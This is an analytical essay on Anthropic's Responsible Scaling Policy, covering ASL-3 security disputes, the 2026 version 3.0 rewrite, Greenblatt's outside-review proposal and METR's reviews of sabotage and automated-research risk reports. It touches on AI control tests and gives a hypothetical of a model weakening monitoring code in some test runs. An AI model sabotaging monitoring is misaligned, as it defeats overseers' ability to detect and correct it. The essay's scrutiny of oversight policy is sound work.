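Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He also told Habryka that the May edit addressed the concern because it excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of RSPs and now worked on Anthropic's, agreed that the threat was out of scope. Karnofsky was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought that security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that risk.

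This defence works only if an "insider" can be someone at a partner company. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity, and he had met nobody outside Anthropic who found that reading natural. He estimated that this reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and others had imagined 50 to 100.

Karnofsky had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, and he did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". On his reading, Anthropic still had to withstand attacks by people who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights. His impression was that it could, though he said that the decision was not his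 and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

Another commenter supported him, pointing out that Amazon had designed its hardware so that even the staff with the most access could not read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that current data centres were not yet secure against someone with unlimited physical access, and cited an Anthropic paper on what stronger protection would require.

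By this stage they were arguing more about how good the security was, which outsiders could not check, than about the footnote. But the exchange supports Greenblatt's original complaint about the wording, because months after the edit, someone who worked closely on the policy could not explain the phrase that determined whom it exempted. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording or a revision in the next version. He also took the dispute as a sign that such detailed rules were probably a bad idea.

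### What the ASL-3 standard achieved

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it had introduced more than 100 new security controls. They included limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary, but hoped they would eventually make it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before anyone noticed. It also still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls. Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related areas, and it reported 5.2%. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements.

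In February 2026, when Anthropic introduced version 3.0, Karnofsky said the standard had led to a concerted effort across the company, in which Anthropic built up its security capacity faster, paid more attention to protecting model weights and put particular work into the data limits. He thought the extra capacity was good but was less sure about the other two, because the effort might have been better spent on less impressive security against a broader range of threats.

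He also said that people had been confused about what ASL-3 security required, which was achievable but not very ambitious on one interpretation and ambitious but not reasonably achievable on another. This is awkward for Greenblatt's defence of the 2024 standard, because naming the attackers had evidently not settled how much protection Anthropic needed. The confusion may also help to explain why the company narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

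Karnofsky was more positive about the ASL-3 rules for deploying a model. Anthropic had made it much harder to trick Claude into helping with certain weapons, and he believed it would not have managed this without something very much like the RSP. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. But he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

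Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections when it rewrote the policy. According to GovAI, version 3.0 commits the company to at least this level of protection at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic made no such commitment to the stronger security that people had expected of ASL-4. Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve that security in time without pausing, or nearly pausing, development.

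## The 2026 rewrite and Greenblatt's case for outside review

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Greenblatt had not expected AI companies to keep such promises. He later wished he had said in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, his 2023 dialogue with Oliver Habryka, that companies probably would not pause unilaterally. If so, the hope was that voluntary policies would instead build consensus about the risks or push companies to develop countermeasures.

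Greenblatt no longer expected companies to commit in advance to specific tests that were hard to game. He thought tests of AI control might work if outsiders ran them, but he did not expect companies to promise those either. He thought companies could instead promise to have a third party review the available evidence, including their safety reports and all relevant internal knowledge. The reviewer would then state publicly how large the risk was and whether the company should disclose anything important it had withheld. Greenblatt said the idea was mostly not his own.

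A company that knows the test in advance can train its model to do well on it, or lobby for a test it expects to pass. It is harder to prepare for a reviewer who can examine any evidence available at the time of the review.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The old policy had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

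Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate research or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states, or the company's own insiders up to the chief executive, could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises research into better security, central records of its AI development, more thorough testing and published reports, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

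Some conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had left out the most likely case, in which it has a close competitor with weaker safeguards.

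The previous version's escape clause applied only if a competitor was crossing a capability threshold or about to. Mowshowitz noted that under the new policy Anthropic could cross a threshold first.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for its safety work. These goals are not firm commitments, though Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable and promises to grade its progress openly. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

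The reporting schedule resembles what Greenblatt asked for in August 2025. Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic must publish a discussion of how such a model changes its risk analysis within 30 days of that decision. It must also publish a similar discussion whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

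Anthropic's own account of the first two and a half years is relevant to both hopes Greenblatt had named. It said the old policy had pushed the company to build better safeguards, particularly classifiers that block help with weapons. But the policy had created little consensus about the risks, because models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them, as Opus 4 had with the weapons threshold. More powerful models were available before longer studies could be finished.

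This supports Greenblatt's doubts about fixing tests in advance, although he worried about companies gaming them, while Anthropic's problem was ambiguous results. It also makes his proposed procedure more useful, since someone has to weigh the evidence when no single test is decisive.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the rewrite, thought that a company should commit in advance only if it could reliably describe the right conditions. He had very little confidence that anyone could do this for a unilateral pause. Whether a pause would help depends on the political situation, what evidence of danger the company can produce, and who would find it convincing. He thought a unilateral pause could be a good idea in plausible circumstances, some of which he had described in a private document that he was considering adapting for publication.

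The old policy also risked committing Anthropic to security it could not achieve in time, since its leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It chose to admit the problem before reaching those levels.

Karnofsky also argued that Risk Reports can be more honest because they cannot block a release, whatever they conclude. If a bad conclusion would stop a launch, the people writing the report would have a reason to avoid reaching one. Habryka made a related objection in 2023, that Anthropic was using one document both to predict its decisions and to bind itself to them. Version 3.0 largely drops the second purpose.

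Habryka agreed that Anthropic should abandon the old policy, which he considered unworkable. He wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he did not think it should stop merely because it had once published a rule. He complained that Anthropic had broken a promise and should be held accountable. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had repeatedly told people that this level of security was unachievable, and he thought Greenblatt could confirm how often he had complained about it.

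He also cited a 2023 exchange in which a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only been describing the text, which had been clear, and had not claimed it would never change. He added that the original plan had depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

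Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, and of who had made important plans because of those promises. He had expected the policy to change fundamentally, as his other large projects had. His earlier writing on if-then commitments had presented them as a route to regulation and suggested escape clauses in case less careful developers got ahead. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky himself had been consistent.

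Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, considered version 3.0 an improvement but criticized the company's past conduct. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that much of the text of version 1.0, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement and counted himself among those at fault. He also said that early discussion of something like version 3.0 had been widely visible to staff from January 2025. That was four months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and Greenblatt objected to the security footnote.

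Habryka has the stronger argument about the promise. The written policy always allowed amendments, but Thomas's admission supports Habryka's account of how employees presented it. Keeping the promise might still not have made anyone safer. One commenter compared a pause commitment to nuclear deterrence, where a threat to retaliate can prevent an attack even if carrying it out afterwards would do no good. Rivals might have behaved differently if they had believed that Anthropic would stop regardless, but there is little evidence for this. They did copy the form of Anthropic's policy, but that does not show that they would have slowed down.

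Greenblatt's earlier position doesn't fully match either side's. In 2025 he argued that a company notably more responsible than its rivals should usually not pause alone, so he had less reason than most critics to regret the loss of the pause commitment itself. His remaining hopes for these policies depended more on what outsiders could learn from them.

### Greenblatt's proposal compared with version 3.0

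Anthropic adopted a form of outside review in version 3.0. It described the review as an experiment because there were no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

| | Greenblatt's proposal | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Not specified | Anthropic, after consulting its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What the reviewer sees | The safety report and all relevant internal knowledge | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions, and answers to some further questions |
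| What the reviewer publishes | The level of risk, and whether the company should disclose more | A review of the evidence, reasoning, risk and redactions |
| What follows from a bad verdict | Not specified | No required delay or change |

The two are closest on publication. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. They also say whether they agree with Anthropic's reasons for its redactions and whether anything hidden from the public matters to their disagreements.

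Version 3.0 and Greenblatt's proposal differ more on access. Imagine that a team at Anthropic finds that a model weakens monitoring code in 2% of test runs. The Risk Report omits this result on the grounds that the test was unrealistic. Under version 3.0, the reviewer would receive an almost unredacted report, but without the result. The reviewer could ask about such tests but might not know to. Greenblatt's reviewer would be entitled to see the result and decide whether it mattered.

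Anthropic's employees provide some protection against this. Staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. One commenter familiar with the company's practices thought that at least a dozen people would quit and blow the whistle if Anthropic hid important evidence to avoid regulation. The same commenter recalled at least one case where the company had not widely disclosed reassuring evidence, for reasons such as commercial sensitivity. Outsiders therefore have to trust insiders about what is missing, which is the problem Greenblatt wanted a third party to address.

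Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone there. Reviewers also need relevant expertise and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic picks its own reviewers, so it can still avoid the strictest ones. Greenblatt's short proposal did not solve this problem either. He may also have a stake in the idea, because his organisation, Redwood Research, has the expertise such reviews require.

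Version 3.0 also requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much information that readers of the public version cannot properly judge its conclusions. For now, a model is highly capable if Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Mowshowitz wanted another threshold well below this, and Anthropic itself said that earlier thresholds might be sensible.

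The exemption for reports without significant redactions assumes that readers can do the reviewer's job. Readers who check the reasoning in a report still can't tell whether Anthropic left out evidence that would have changed it.

If a review is unfavourable, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already pose. Greenblatt did not propose a penalty either, so any pressure on Anthropic would have to come from people who read the review.

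Mowshowitz thought this relied too much on trust, because Anthropic asks for strong arguments but judges the strength of its own. He doubted that he and the company would agree on when those arguments stopped being convincing, and he trusted some of its competitors even less to judge theirs. Anthropic partly agrees. It says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's arguments are adequate.

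A remark by Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests why it matters who assesses the risk. Someone had claimed that safety leaders at Anthropic were telling people that alignment was solved. Greenblatt guessed that this was "probably like half true" and that people were saying alignment would be fairly easy and others should work on something else. He disagreed with them but thought they should feel free to share their view, preferably in public where others could respond. If some of those who assess the risk share this optimism, an outside reviewer is more likely to question it.

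### METR's verdict on the February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic had tried outside review before it wrote the practice into its policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material.

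In March 2026, METR similarly reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a revised version during the review. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revised one. METR would publish another review if the final text differed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3.0 in February 2026. The company said that its current models did not yet require external review but that it was already running pilots. In the section on automated research, it argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research in any field. METR (2026) assessed this argument using non-public material from Anthropic and concluded on 8 May that the report did not adequately support it. METR later updated its *Review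 of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and explained the differences in an appendix, but its verdict did not change.

A claim that the risk is very low can be true even if it is poorly supported. In his reading of the Risk Report, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's models could not yet automate research to the degree that worried him. But he said the models were now passing the tests meant to detect this ability, so the company was relying on informal judgement. A company relying on such judgement could be right about its current model and still fail to notice when a later one became dangerous.

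Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model fell short of a threshold, so METR's finding would have been a reason to strengthen safeguards, although Anthropic would still have had the final say. Under version 3.0, the automated-research threshold applies only once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it, so an inadequate argument that the model falls short no longer triggers anything by itself.

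The verdict also came more than ten weeks after Anthropic published the report. For compulsory reviews, Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. Even 30 days could be slow for a company that, by Mowshowitz's estimate, was releasing a model every two months.

Anthropic amended its policy twice more after METR's review, in May and July. By the time Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August, the Trust could request an external review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that the Trust had not requested one and thought it should at least do so next time. He also complained that Anthropic had conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

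The closest thing to Greenblatt's proposal was a review conducted outside Anthropic's policy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR independently assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated publicly that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This gave readers some of the assurance about hidden information that Greenblatt had wanted. But the review was a pilot covering one month and one kind of risk, and Greenblatt had wanted companies to commit to such reviews in advance.
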